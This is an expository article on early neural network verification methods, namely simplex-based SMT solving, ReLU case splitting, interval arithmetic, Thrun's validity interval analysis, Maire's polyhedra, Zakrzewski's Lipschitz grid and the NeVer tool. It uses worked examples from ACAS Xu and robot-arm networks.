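# Linear programming, SMT solvers and abstract interpretation in neural network verification: the methods before and around Reluplex

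## The verification question, the simplex method and SMT solvers

Neural network verification is the problem of deciding whether any input in a given region can make a trained network produce a forbidden output. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot settle the question. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and this size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network is a continuous function and could still give a wrong advisory at points between those tested.

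The Reluplex solver combines two older tools: the simplex method for linear constraints, which dates from 1947, and the SMT solver, a program that uses both logical search and arithmetic. A competing family of verifiers is based on abstract interpretation, a way of analysing ordinary computer programs. All of these methods are simple enough to run by hand on small examples.

### Networks and properties

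A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. With V for a layer's values, W for its weights and B for its biases, layer i computes

V_i = act(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i).

The output layer often has no activation function. If no layer had one, the whole network would be a single linear function plus a constant, and verifying it would be easy.

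The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is active and returns z; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Its graph therefore consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It has no straight piece, which makes it awkward for tools that work with linear constraints.

A property, in the form that most of these tools accept, consists of linear constraints on the inputs and linear constraints on the outputs. The textbook by Albarghouthi (2021), *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls them the precondition and the postcondition: whenever the input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. One of the ACAS Xu properties has the precondition that the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second,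 while the drone itself flies at 1,145 or more. The postcondition is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500. (The lowest score wins, so a low score here means that the network does not panic about a slow and distant aircraft.)

Local robustness has the same form. A network is locally robust at a chosen input if every input within a given distance of it gets the same label. For an image c that the network labels "cat", the precondition might let each pixel change by at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the "cat" output stays above the "dog" output. The condition on each pixel, |x_i − c_i| ≤ 0.1, is a pair of linear inequalities.

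None of this proves that a network is correct. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can write down mathematically what recognising a cat involves, so verifiers prove narrower statements that people can write down. He and others think that finding the right statements is harder than verifying them.

A tiny network, adapted from the running example of Katz and colleagues, will serve to compare methods. It has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

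f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For positive x, the second unit returns 0 and the output is x. For negative x, the first unit returns 0, the second returns −x, and the output is −(−x) = x. So f(x) equals x everywhere. The property to verify is that |f(x) − x| ≤ 1/4 for every x in [−1, 1]. It holds because the difference is always 0.

### Why a verifier searches for a violation

A property covers every input in its region, and no program can check infinitely many inputs one at a time. Verifiers therefore search for a single input that violates the property. Their query is a conjunction of three conditions: the precondition holds, the output is the one the network computes from the input, and the postcondition fails. For the running example, the query is to find an x between −1 and 1 for which f(x) − x is greater than 1/4 or less than −1/4.

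If a solver returns SAT (satisfiable), it also returns values for the variables. The input values are a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on them. If the solver returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no input violates the property, so the property is proved. This convention confuses newcomers because UNSAT sounds like a failure.

Today's tools still work this way. They share a query language, VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes its original version as a subset of the linear-arithmetic part of SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives version 2.0 a formal grammar and meaning, and queries are still written as assertions about a network's inputs and outputs. In the field's annual competition, each specification defines what a counterexample looks like (Ladner,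 Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). For a classifier with ten labels, the robustness query is therefore an "or" over the nine other labels, satisfied if any of them gets the highest score.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when it is false. A sound verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real counterexample, and *incomplete* if it may answer "unknown" however long it runs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Completeness doesn't guarantee a timely answer, and a complete verifier that needs a century for a query is no more useful on that query than an incomplete one that answers "unknown". The competition's scoring reflects both points. A correct verdict in either direction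 earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns 0. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof, because it can produce an input for the organisers to run.

Floating-point rounding complicates all of these definitions. Solvers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round when they run it. Roy and colleagues list this mismatch among the ways a verdict can be unsound. It also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. In 2026 the competition's organisers ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed reference program and required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise a rival tool that had answered UNSAT.

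### Linear programs and the feasibility phase of simplex

A linear program is the problem of optimising a linear function, or finding any solution, under linear equations and inequalities. In the standard example, a farmer with limited land, fertiliser and pesticide divides a field between wheat and barley to make the most profit. George Dantzig devised the simplex method for such problems in 1947. Its first phase finds a point that satisfies all the constraints, and its second phase moves from there to the best one. The farmer can skip the first phase because his current crops already fit within his land and supplies. A verifier only needs to know whether a point satisfying the constraints exists, so it can stop after the first phase, as the blog post *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* explains.

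The textbook form of phase one builds an auxiliary optimisation problem whose best value is zero exactly when the original constraints have a solution. SMT solvers mostly use a variant that repairs one violated constraint at a time. This variant needs the constraints written as equations between variables, plus a lower and an upper bound on each variable (either bound may be infinite). For example, the inequality y − x ≤ 1 becomes the equation s₁ = y − x and the bound s₁ ≤ 1, where s₁ is a new variable.

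The equations form the *tableau*. Each row expresses one *basic* variable, on the left side, in terms of the *nonbasic* variables on the right. The algorithm keeps a current value for every variable. All values start at 0, which satisfies every equation but may violate some bounds. The algorithm then tries to bring every variable within its bounds while keeping the equations satisfied.

If a nonbasic variable violates a bound, an *update* sets it to an allowed value and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A basic variable cannot be set directly, because its row determines its value. If it violates a bound, the algorithm looks in that row for a nonbasic variable with slack, meaning one that can move in the direction that reduces the violation without crossing a bound of its own. A *pivot* then exchanges the two variables by solving the row for the nonbasic one and substituting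 the result into the other rows. The violating variable is now nonbasic, and an update moves it to its bound. If no nonbasic variable in the row has slack, the constraints have no solution, and the algorithm stops with *failure*. If every variable is within its bounds, it stops with a solution.

*A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) illustrates all of these moves with two variables, x and y. The constraints are −8 ≤ x ≤ −4, y − x ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ −3. In the run below, s₁ stands for y − x, s₂ stands for x + y, and the bounds arrive one at a time.

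| Bound added | Move | Tableau afterwards | x | y | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | start | s₁ = −x + y, s₂ = x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≤ −4 | update x | unchanged | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| x ≥ −8 | none needed | unchanged | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| s₁ ≤ 1 | pivot s₁ with y, set s₁ to 1 | y = x + s₁, s₂ = 2x + s₁ | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
| s₂ ≥ −3 | failure | unchanged | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

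The fourth line shows how slack determines which variable to exchange. To lower s₁ = −x + y from 4 to 1, the algorithm could raise x or lower y. Since x is already at its upper bound of −4 and y has no bounds, the algorithm exchanges y. In the last line, s₂ has to rise from −7 to −3. Its row is s₂ = 2x + s₁, and both x and s₁ are at their upper bounds, so s₂ cannot increase.

That failure also gives a short proof that the constraints have no solution. The row follows from the original equations, so it holds for every possible solution, and with the bounds it gives s₂ ≤ 2(−4) + 1 = −7, which contradicts s₂ ≥ −3. Anyone can check this without trusting the program that found it. The proof uses only three of the four bounds, since it doesn't need x ≥ −8, and an SMT solver uses this fact.

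Repairing one violated bound can break another, and Albarghouthi compares the process to a game of Whac-A-Mole. In his example, the constraints are x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5, and the starting point (0, 0) violates the second. Moving x to −1 repairs it but makes x + y negative. Another pivot leads to (−2/3, 2/3), which satisfies all three constraints. The algorithm is guaranteed to terminate if it puts the variables in a fixed order and always chooses the first eligible one. This is Bland's rule, which ensures that the same set of basic variables never recurs, but it is slow. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) reports that most solvers choose pivots by a faster heuristic that might in principle loop forever, and switch to Bland's rule once the number of pivots passes a cap.

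### How an SMT solver uses simplex

Simplex handles constraints that must all hold together, but it can't handle "or", which appears often in verification queries. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can, because they decide logical combinations of constraints from a theory such as linear arithmetic. In a small example from *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas*, King (2014) asks whether x + y < 3, y ≥ 0 and x = 4 can all be true of real numbers. A purely logical program would treat these as three unrelated statements that could all be true, but arithmetic rules this out because x = 4 and y ≥ 0 make x + y at least 4.

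SMT solvers usually follow a design called DPLL(T), which separates the logical search from the arithmetic. DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is a search procedure for formulas made of true-or-false variables. It picks a variable, tries a value, works out what that choice forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The T stands for theory. In DPLL(T), a SAT engine runs this search, treating each inequality as a true-or-false variable, and a theory solver, here simplex, checks whether the inequalities chosen so far can all hold at once.

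Given Albarghouthi's formula "x ≥ 10, and either x < 0 or y ≥ 0", the SAT engine might first make x ≥ 10 and x < 0 both true, which satisfies the formula's logical structure. The theory solver finds that the two conflict, so the SAT engine adds the rule that they can't both be true and searches again. It then chooses x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0, for which the theory solver finds the values x = 10 and y = 0.

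The set of conflicting inequalities that the theory solver returns is called an *explanation*, and keeping it small matters a great deal. In the simplex run above, the explanation is x ≤ −4, s₁ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ −3. Because it omits x ≥ −8, the SAT engine can rule out these three inequalities together, whatever other bounds it places on x. Dutertre and de Moura had seen large improvements when they moved from an older solver from their group to ones that produced minimal explanations.

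Dutertre and de Moura's 2006 paper redesigned the theory solver around the SAT engine's frequent backtracking. Earlier solvers added a row to the tableau for each new inequality and removed it on backtracking, sometimes after an extra pivot. Dutertre and de Moura fix all the equations at the start. They give every linear expression in the formula its own variable, so that "x + y ≤ 2 or x + 2y − z ≥ 6" becomes "s₁ ≤ 2 or s₂ ≥ 6". During the search, only the bounds on variables change, so the solver backtracks by restoring the old bounds from a stack, without pivoting. It can also keep the last assignment that satisfied all the bounds, because that assignment still satisfies the bounds that remain. In the example, dropping s₂ ≥ −3 leaves the solver with the valid point x = −4, y = −3.

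The solver also makes some deductions that take little computation, which is known as theory propagation. Once x ≥ 5 holds, x ≥ 3 must be true and x ≤ 2 must be false, so the SAT engine need not guess either of them. The solver can also deduce bounds from the rows of the tableau. From s₂ = 2x + s₁ with x ≤ −4 and s₁ ≤ 1, it follows that s₂ ≤ −7, so the solver could have marked s₂ ≥ −3 as false before the SAT engine tried it. How much propagation to do is an empirical question. In tests with the earlier solver Simplics, a fast, incomplete form worked better than either exhaustive propagation, which took too much time, or no propagation.

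Simplex tends to set a variable exactly to its bound, which a strict bound such as s > 1/4 does not allow. Strict bounds arise naturally in verification, because the negation of "at most 1/4" is "more than 1/4". Dutertre and de Moura replace s > 1/4 with s ≥ 1/4 + δ, where δ stands for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. The solver does not assign δ a number during the search. It represents every bound and every value as a pair, a number plus a multiple of δ, and compares the numbers first, using the multiples of δ only to break ties. If it finds a solution, some small positive number can always replace δ, because the problem contains finitely many inequalities.

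The new solver finished 1,281 of 1,343 standard benchmarks, with an hour allowed for each. Yices, the best of the earlier solvers that ran on the full set, finished 1,114. According to King and Barrett, by 2013 the algorithm was the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, Yices, MathSAT and CVC4.

### What goes wrong with ReLU units

A tableau can represent a network's weighted sums directly, but not its ReLU units, because no list of linear constraints describes a ReLU exactly. If two points satisfy a list of linear constraints, so does every point on the line segment between them. The graph of y = ReLU(z) lacks this property. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on it, but their midpoint (0, 1/2) does not, because ReLU(0) = 0.

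With "or", an exact description is easy:

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

The first half covers the active state and the second the inactive one. An SMT solver can take this encoding directly, and the formula for a whole network grows linearly with the network's size. The formula represents the network's behaviour exactly, so a solver that decides it is a complete verifier, at least for the network as a function on real numbers.

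A *case split* divides a query into two, one that assumes a given ReLU is active and one that assumes it is inactive. Splitting on all n ReLUs in a network can produce 2^n queries, each a linear problem that simplex can solve.

The running example has two units and therefore four combinations of active and inactive units. If x ≥ 0 and −x ≤ 0, the first unit is active and the second inactive, so f(x) = x − 0 and the difference f(x) − x is 0. If x ≤ 0 and −x ≥ 0, then f(x) = 0 − (−x), and the difference is again 0. The other two combinations force x to be 0, where the difference is also 0. In each combination, simplex has to rule out two possible violations, a difference above 1/4 and one below −1/4. All eight resulting linear problems are unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

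Eight combinations are easy to check, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. A good solver will not check them all, since one explanation can rule out a vast number at once. Even so, Katz and colleagues found that the combinatorial explosion occurs in practice as well as in theory, and that the plain encoding works only for very small networks. The problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

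A verifier can reduce the number of splits because it only needs to split on *unstable* ReLUs, those whose input can be positive or negative within the region being checked. If the property in the running example covered only x between 1/2 and 1, the first unit would always be active and the second always inactive, so the verifier would have only one combination to check. Good bounds on each unit's input therefore help even a complete verifier. Reluplex also adds rules to the simplex method that often let it postpone or avoid a split.

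The encoding with "or" does not work for sigmoid units, because no finite number of straight pieces reproduces the curve. One alternative, which Albarghouthi describes, is to cover the curve with boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything from 0.5 to about 0.73. This is a *relaxation*, a looser set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. An UNSAT answer is still trustworthy, because if the relaxation contains no violation, the network has none. But a SAT answer may be a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that exists in the relaxation but not in the real network.

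### Interval arithmetic

Cousot and Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyze programs. It over-approximates from the start, running the computation on simple shapes that enclose all possible values instead of solving constraints. The simplest shape is an interval [l, u], and for a network with several inputs the intervals together form a box.

The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205]. Multiplying an interval by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the output interval. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(2a + b) with a in [0, 1] and b in [2, 3], the sum lies in [2, 5], and the ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. Each rule returns an interval that contains all the true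 results, and chaining the rules through the layers preserves this, so the method is sound. It also takes very little computation, because one pass through the network, with two numbers per unit instead of one, covers an infinite set of inputs. If the final interval satisfies the postcondition, the property holds; otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Intervals lose precision because they don't record how values depend on one another. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], adding the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 1], as though the two terms could vary independently.

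The running example suffers in the same way. With x in [−1, 1], the interval for −x is [−1, 1] as well. Each ReLU returns [0, 1]. Their difference, f(x), lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. So far the bound is perfect, because f really does take every value from −1 to 1. What has disappeared is the fact that f(x) moves in step with x. Subtracting x, which also lies in [−1, 1], gives

f(x) − x ∈ [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2].

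The property requires the difference to stay within [−1/4, 1/4]. It holds, because the true difference is 0, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it. The difference could reach the upper bound of 2 only if the network returned 1 for the input −1, and it returns −1.

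## Validity interval analysis: simplex applied to one layer at a time (1994)

Interval arithmetic moves bounds only from the inputs to the outputs. In 1994 Sebastian Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described a method that also moves them backwards and uses simplex to tighten them at every layer. He wanted to extract readable if-then rules from neural networks, not to certify them. Several groups were working on this because neural networks had a reputation for being incomprehensible. Most of their methods translated each unit into its own rule, which works only if each unit stands for something clear. Many networks spread a concept over several units instead, so Thrun looked for rules about the whole network, of the form "if the input lies in this box, then the class is C". He needed what people would now call a verifier to prove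 that these rules describe the network.

### Bounds in both directions

Thrun's *validity interval analysis* gives each unit an interval in which its value must lie. For a sigmoid unit the default is [0, 1], which allows every possible output. The user narrows some of the intervals, and the algorithm then looks for a contradiction, meaning that no input can put every unit inside its interval at once.

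Consider two neighbouring layers. Unit i in the later layer computes a weighted sum z_i = Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i of the earlier layer's values x_k, where θ_i is its bias, and returns x_i = σ(z_i). The sigmoid σ is not linear, but it always increases, so it has an inverse, σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Requiring x_i to lie between a_i and b_i is therefore the same as requiring

σ⁻¹(a_i) ≤ Σ_k w_ik x_k + θ_i ≤ σ⁻¹(b_i).

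These constraints are linear in the earlier layer's values. An interval endpoint of 0 or 1 becomes minus or plus infinity and so imposes no constraint. Together with the earlier layer's intervals, the constraints form a linear program that involves no approximation.

In the forward phase, simplex finds the smallest and largest value of each z_i that the constraints allow. Applying σ to these gives new bounds for unit i, which the algorithm keeps if they are tighter than the old ones. In the backward phase, simplex does the same for each x_k in the earlier layer. Both phases need simplex to find a feasible point and then optimise from it. The algorithm works through all pairs of neighbouring layers and then repeats. Since an interval can only shrink or stay the same, the process converges.

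To prove a rule, Thrun assumes its negation and looks for a contradiction. Suppose class C means that the output exceeds 0.5. To prove "if the input lies in box I, the class is C", the algorithm starts with the input intervals of I and an output interval of [0, 0.5]. If any interval becomes empty, no input in the box produces an output in [0, 0.5], so the rule holds. This corresponds to an UNSAT result from an SMT solver.

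One of Thrun's own test networks is small enough to check by hand. It approximates XOR, so its output should be close to 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, reran his experiment and printed the weights, here rounded:

h₁ = σ(−4.60x₁ + 4.74x₂ + 2.74)

h₂ = σ(−3.19x₁ + 2.90x₂ − 1.50)

y = σ(−4.57h₁ + 4.65h₂ + 2.10)

Validity interval analysis can prove the rule "if x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, then y > 0.5", with both inputs in [0, 1]. The forward phase puts h₁ between 0.996 and 0.999, and h₂ between 0.546 and 0.803. The negation, y ≤ 0.5, becomes −4.57h₁ + 4.65h₂ + 2.10 ≤ 0, because σ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. The left side is smallest at h₁ = 0.999 and h₂ = 0.546, where it is about 0.07. The constraints therefore have no solution, so the rule holds for every point in the box.

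### Why it misses correct rules

The method is sound because each step discards only values that the constraints exclude, so it never removes a real violation. It is incomplete because intervals can remain even when no violation exists. Thrun attributes this to the linear programs analysing each layer independently, which narrows the intervals less than it should and can cause the method to miss correct rules.

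A toy network shows what the backward phase adds and where it fails. Let the input x lie in [−1, 1], let the hidden units compute σ(x) and σ(−x), and let the output be σ(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The two hidden values add up to 1, so the output is always 0.5. The rule to prove is that the output stays below 0.6. Each hidden value lies in [0.269, 0.731], and the forward phase can only use these intervals to bound the output by 0.614, which is too loose to prove the rule.

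The backward phase completes the proof. An output of at least 0.6 requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.405. Neither value can exceed 0.731, so each must be at least 0.674. σ(x) ≥ 0.674 requires x to be at least 0.73, and σ(−x) ≥ 0.674 requires x to be at most −0.73. No input can satisfy both conditions, so the rule holds.

If we now duplicate each hidden unit and let the output be σ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2), the output is still always 0.5. The negated rule requires the four values to add up to at least 2.405. Any three can contribute up to 2.193, so the fourth must be at least 0.212, and its interval already starts at 0.269. No hidden interval shrinks, and the algorithm stops without a proof. It cannot exclude the case where all four units are high at once, which would require x to be both positive and negative. The first layer's constraints forbid this, but the second layer's linear program receives only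 the separate intervals, which allow it. Later verifiers that pass a box from layer to layer lose information in the same way.

Thrun considered replacing linear programming with a nonlinear optimiser that handles several layers together. That could prove more rules, but he warned that efficient nonlinear methods might also produce rules that are false of the network. (An optimiser that stops at a local maximum, for instance, has not found a valid upper bound.)

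Splitting the input box is safer. If x lies in [0, 1], two of the four hidden values lie in [0.5, 0.731] and the other two in [0.269, 0.5]. The negated rule then forces x to be at least 0.73 and at most 0.23, which is impossible. The other half of the range works the same way. Thrun describes a search that starts from the most general rules, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C", and replaces each rule it can't prove with rules about smaller boxes.

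### The robot arm

In his main experiment, Thrun used the opposite search, which starts from single points. He trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to model a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints. The network takes the joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip and the angle of its hand. The arm stands on a table, so a configuration is unsafe if it puts the tip below the table's surface.

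The algorithm picked a random configuration and enlarged a box around it in small steps, checking after each step that the whole box still belonged to one class. It began a new rule whenever a random configuration was not covered by any earlier rule. Some boxes grew very large. Starting from joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees, the algorithm found the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3. This rule drops eight of the ten original bounds and covers 17.1% of all configurations.

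| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The rules overlap a good deal, since ten boxes of 9.79% each would cover nearly the whole input space if they did not overlap. Thrun also writes that 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the input space. This is hard to reconcile with his table, in which the first 100 rules cover 47.8%. The table's figure is the more cautious one to rely on.

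Either way, progress slows sharply, mostly because the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations is curved, while the rules are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Even a straight boundary is a problem if it is slanted. The largest such box inside a right-angled triangle covers half of it and leaves two smaller triangles. Two more boxes bring the coverage to 75%, and another four to 87.5%, so each halving of the gap takes twice as many new boxes as the last. No finite number of boxes fills the triangle, and Thrun says the same of his robot arm.

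Loose bounds probably add to the problem near the boundary, where the predicted height of the tip is close to zero and a small overestimate is enough to block a correct box. Thrun doesn't report how many correct boxes his method rejected, so the size of this effect is unknown. He gives no running times either, though he mentions that each check needs many linear programs and that convergence was reasonably fast. The rules are theorems about the network, so they keep the real arm off the table only to the extent that the network predicts its position accurately.

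### Polyhedra instead of boxes

*Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) treats rule extraction as an inversion problem, where the goal is to find all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. It uses polyhedra, which are regions defined by any list of linear inequalities. Unlike a box, a polyhedron can represent the toy network's constraint h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ ≥ 2.405 exactly.

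Going backwards through a weighted sum takes only substitution. If the region is Cy ≤ d and y = Wx + b, then the inputs that reach it are those with CWx ≤ d − Cb. Going backwards through the activation function is harder. As Forets and Schilling explain, Maire approximated the sigmoid with straight pieces. Each combination of pieces across a layer's units can produce its own polyhedron, so the result is a union of many polyhedra. Finer pieces follow the sigmoid more closely, so Maire could make his rules as faithful to the network as he liked. But with k layers of n units and p pieces per unit, the number of polyhedra can grow like p^(kn). In 2003 Breutel and Maire added a further approximation, based on nonlinear optimisation, to handle larger networks.

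Maire's assumptions excluded the ReLU. Forets and Schilling extended his method to it by separately handling the inactive piece, where the ReLU outputs 0. They include that piece's whole region if the target set contains 0 and leave it out otherwise. They then inverted a small ReLU network that they had trained to approximate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20. Outputs between 100 and 105 came from inputs near −79 and 70, whereas the real parabola reaches those values near ±45. Finding this discrepancy by testing would have required guessing which inputs to try. Forets and Schilling think that researchers overlooked Maire's work partly because piecewise linear activations were not in use at the time.

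### Zakrzewski's grid of test points

Work on aircraft software led to a method that uses no linear programs. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent for the aerospace supplier Simmonds Precision, Radoslaw Zakrzewski wanted to replace large look-up tables with networks, for example to calculate how much fuel is in a tank. ACAS Xu's designers later had the same motive. He argued that although training may be unpredictable, a trained feed-forward network is a fixed function and should be no harder to certify than a table. The European version, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), has a priority date of December 1999. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) presented the method at a neural network conference.

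The method runs the network on a regular grid of inputs and bounds its output between the grid points. The bounds use a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the output can change, calculated from the weights and the steepest slope of the activation function. Suppose K is 2, two neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart, and the outputs there are 0.50 and 0.54. The output can rise from either point at a rate of at most 2, and the two limits meet at 0.62, so the output cannot exceed 0.62 between the points. By the same reasoning, it cannot fall below 0.42. A similar calculation with the gradients of the network and the table bounds the difference between their outputs.

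Zakrzewski concedes that the procedure is "not particularly elegant", but its bounds are guaranteed, and a finer grid tightens them if they are too loose. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 points per axis, it has a million points for three inputs, as in one of his fuel examples, and a trillion for six. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the approach to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings. For these networks, according to the patent, the guarantee depends on an accurate simulation of the sensors.

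### The claim of 2010

In 1994 Thrun proved statements about infinitely many inputs to a trained sigmoid network. Sixteen years later, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella wrote that to the best of their knowledge nobody had yet investigated "formal verification of a functional Machine Learning technique". Their references do not include Thrun, Maire or Zakrzewski. They used "functional" to distinguish their networks, which are stateless and work on continuous values, from earlier research on adaptive agents with discrete states. Thrun's networks were also stateless and continuous, so the claim is wrong even in this narrower sense. His main example, like theirs, was a robot arm.

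Although Thrun used his algorithm to extract rules rather than to verify a specification, it can check any box and class that a user supplies, and he himself wrote of verifying rules. In *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued that rule extraction qualifies as a formal method, even though the literature had not classed it as one. Zakrzewski called his own work verification from the start.

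The oversight was easy to make because the earlier work had appeared in neural network venues and a patent. Pulina and Tacchella's paper was the first relevant one that a blogger found in the software verification literature while looking for recent work (decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, 2016). Pulina and Tacchella later revised the history themselves. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), which they wrote with Leofante and Narodytska, dates the first attempts to the early 2000s and cites Zakrzewski, but calls their own 2010 paper seminal. Thrun's method is older still. The 2010 paper's novelty was its method. Its tool, NeVer, gave an approximation of the network to an existing constraint solver and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample.

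## NeVer: sigmoid networks given to SMT solvers (2010–2012)

Thrun's linear programs handled one layer at a time and lost track of how the hidden units depend on one another. Pulina and Tacchella's NeVer instead describes the whole network in a single formula, which it passes to an SMT solver called HySAT. Its networks have one hidden layer of sigmoid units and one output without an activation function:

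ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + … + c_mσ(y_m) + d.

Here y_j is the weighted sum of the inputs to hidden unit j, plus the unit's bias. A network is safe if ν(x) stays between two thresholds, l and h, for every input in its domain.

### Replacing the sigmoid with boxes

Theories that include functions such as the sigmoid are undecidable, so NeVer covers the curve with boxes of width p. The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so over any interval of width p it rises by at most p/4:

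σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4.

A box that starts at z = kp, for a whole number k, only needs to cover outputs from σ(kp) to σ(kp) + p/4. With p = 0.5, an input between 0 and 0.5 gives an output between 0.5 and 0.625. The curve reaches 0.622, so the box fits closely. The fit is looser further out. Between 1 and 1.5, the curve rises from 0.731 to 0.818, but the box reaches 0.856. Two infinitely long boxes cover the flat tails. Where σ is below p/4, the output can be anything from 0 to p/4, and the upper tail works the same way.

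Each box becomes a statement of the form "if the unit's input lies in this interval, its output lies in that one". NeVer adds the weighted sums, the input ranges and the negated property (the output is below l or above h). The result is a Boolean combination of linear constraints that relaxes the network, so if HySAT finds it unsatisfiable, the real network is safe.

### The refinement loop

A solution to the formula may be a spurious counterexample, so NeVer runs the real network on the inputs that HySAT returns. If the real output also crosses a threshold, the network is unsafe and NeVer stops. Otherwise it divides p by a fixed rate, builds narrower boxes and calls HySAT again.

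NeVer can verify the network with four hidden units on which Thrun's method failed. Two of the units compute σ(x) and two compute σ(−x), so their values always add up to 2, and NeVer must prove that the sum stays below 2.405. At p = 0.5, the solver can choose x = 0 and set every unit to 0.625, the top of its box, for a sum of 2.5. The real sum is 2, so this counterexample is spurious. Each unit can exceed its true value by at most p/4, which limits the sum to 2 + p. If NeVer divides p by 1.1 each time, as in the published experiments, p falls to about 0.376 after three refinements. The sum is then at most 2.376, and the proof succeeds. NeVer's formula contains a single x, so the solver must use the same value of x for all four units.

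For any network of this kind, the boxes shift the output by at most (p/4)(|c₁| + … + |c_m|). The loop therefore proves every property that holds with some margin, though a smaller margin requires a smaller p. NeVer is not strictly complete, because if the true output just touches a threshold, the boxes generally overshoot it at every p and the loop never ends.

Pulina and Tacchella took the idea from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for verifying hardware and software. A guided method uses the spurious counterexample to identify which part of the abstraction allowed it, and refines that part. NeVer uses the counterexample only as a sign that the abstraction was too coarse, and narrows every box of every unit, so they call their refinement "counterexample-triggered". It is simple to program, but much of the added precision goes to places that don't need it.

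### A second robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella's test case was the PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. Their network had three hidden units and predicted one coordinate of the arm tip's position from the six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with positions within 0.35 m of the centre of the workspace, so they wanted its predictions to stay within ±0.35 m.

The network was good by ordinary standards. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the root mean squared error was 2.4 cm and the largest error was 12.3 cm. But NeVer found the network unsafe at the desired range, so the researchers widened the thresholds until a proof succeeded and then narrowed them again.

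| Thresholds (m) | Verdict | Rounds of the loop | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

So for some joint angles the network predicts a position more than 0.55 m from the centre, at least 20 cm beyond anything in its training data. Cross-validation had not revealed this. The proved range of ±0.575 m is about 64% wider than the desired one, and Pulina and Tacchella admit that it would not be good enough for a practical application.

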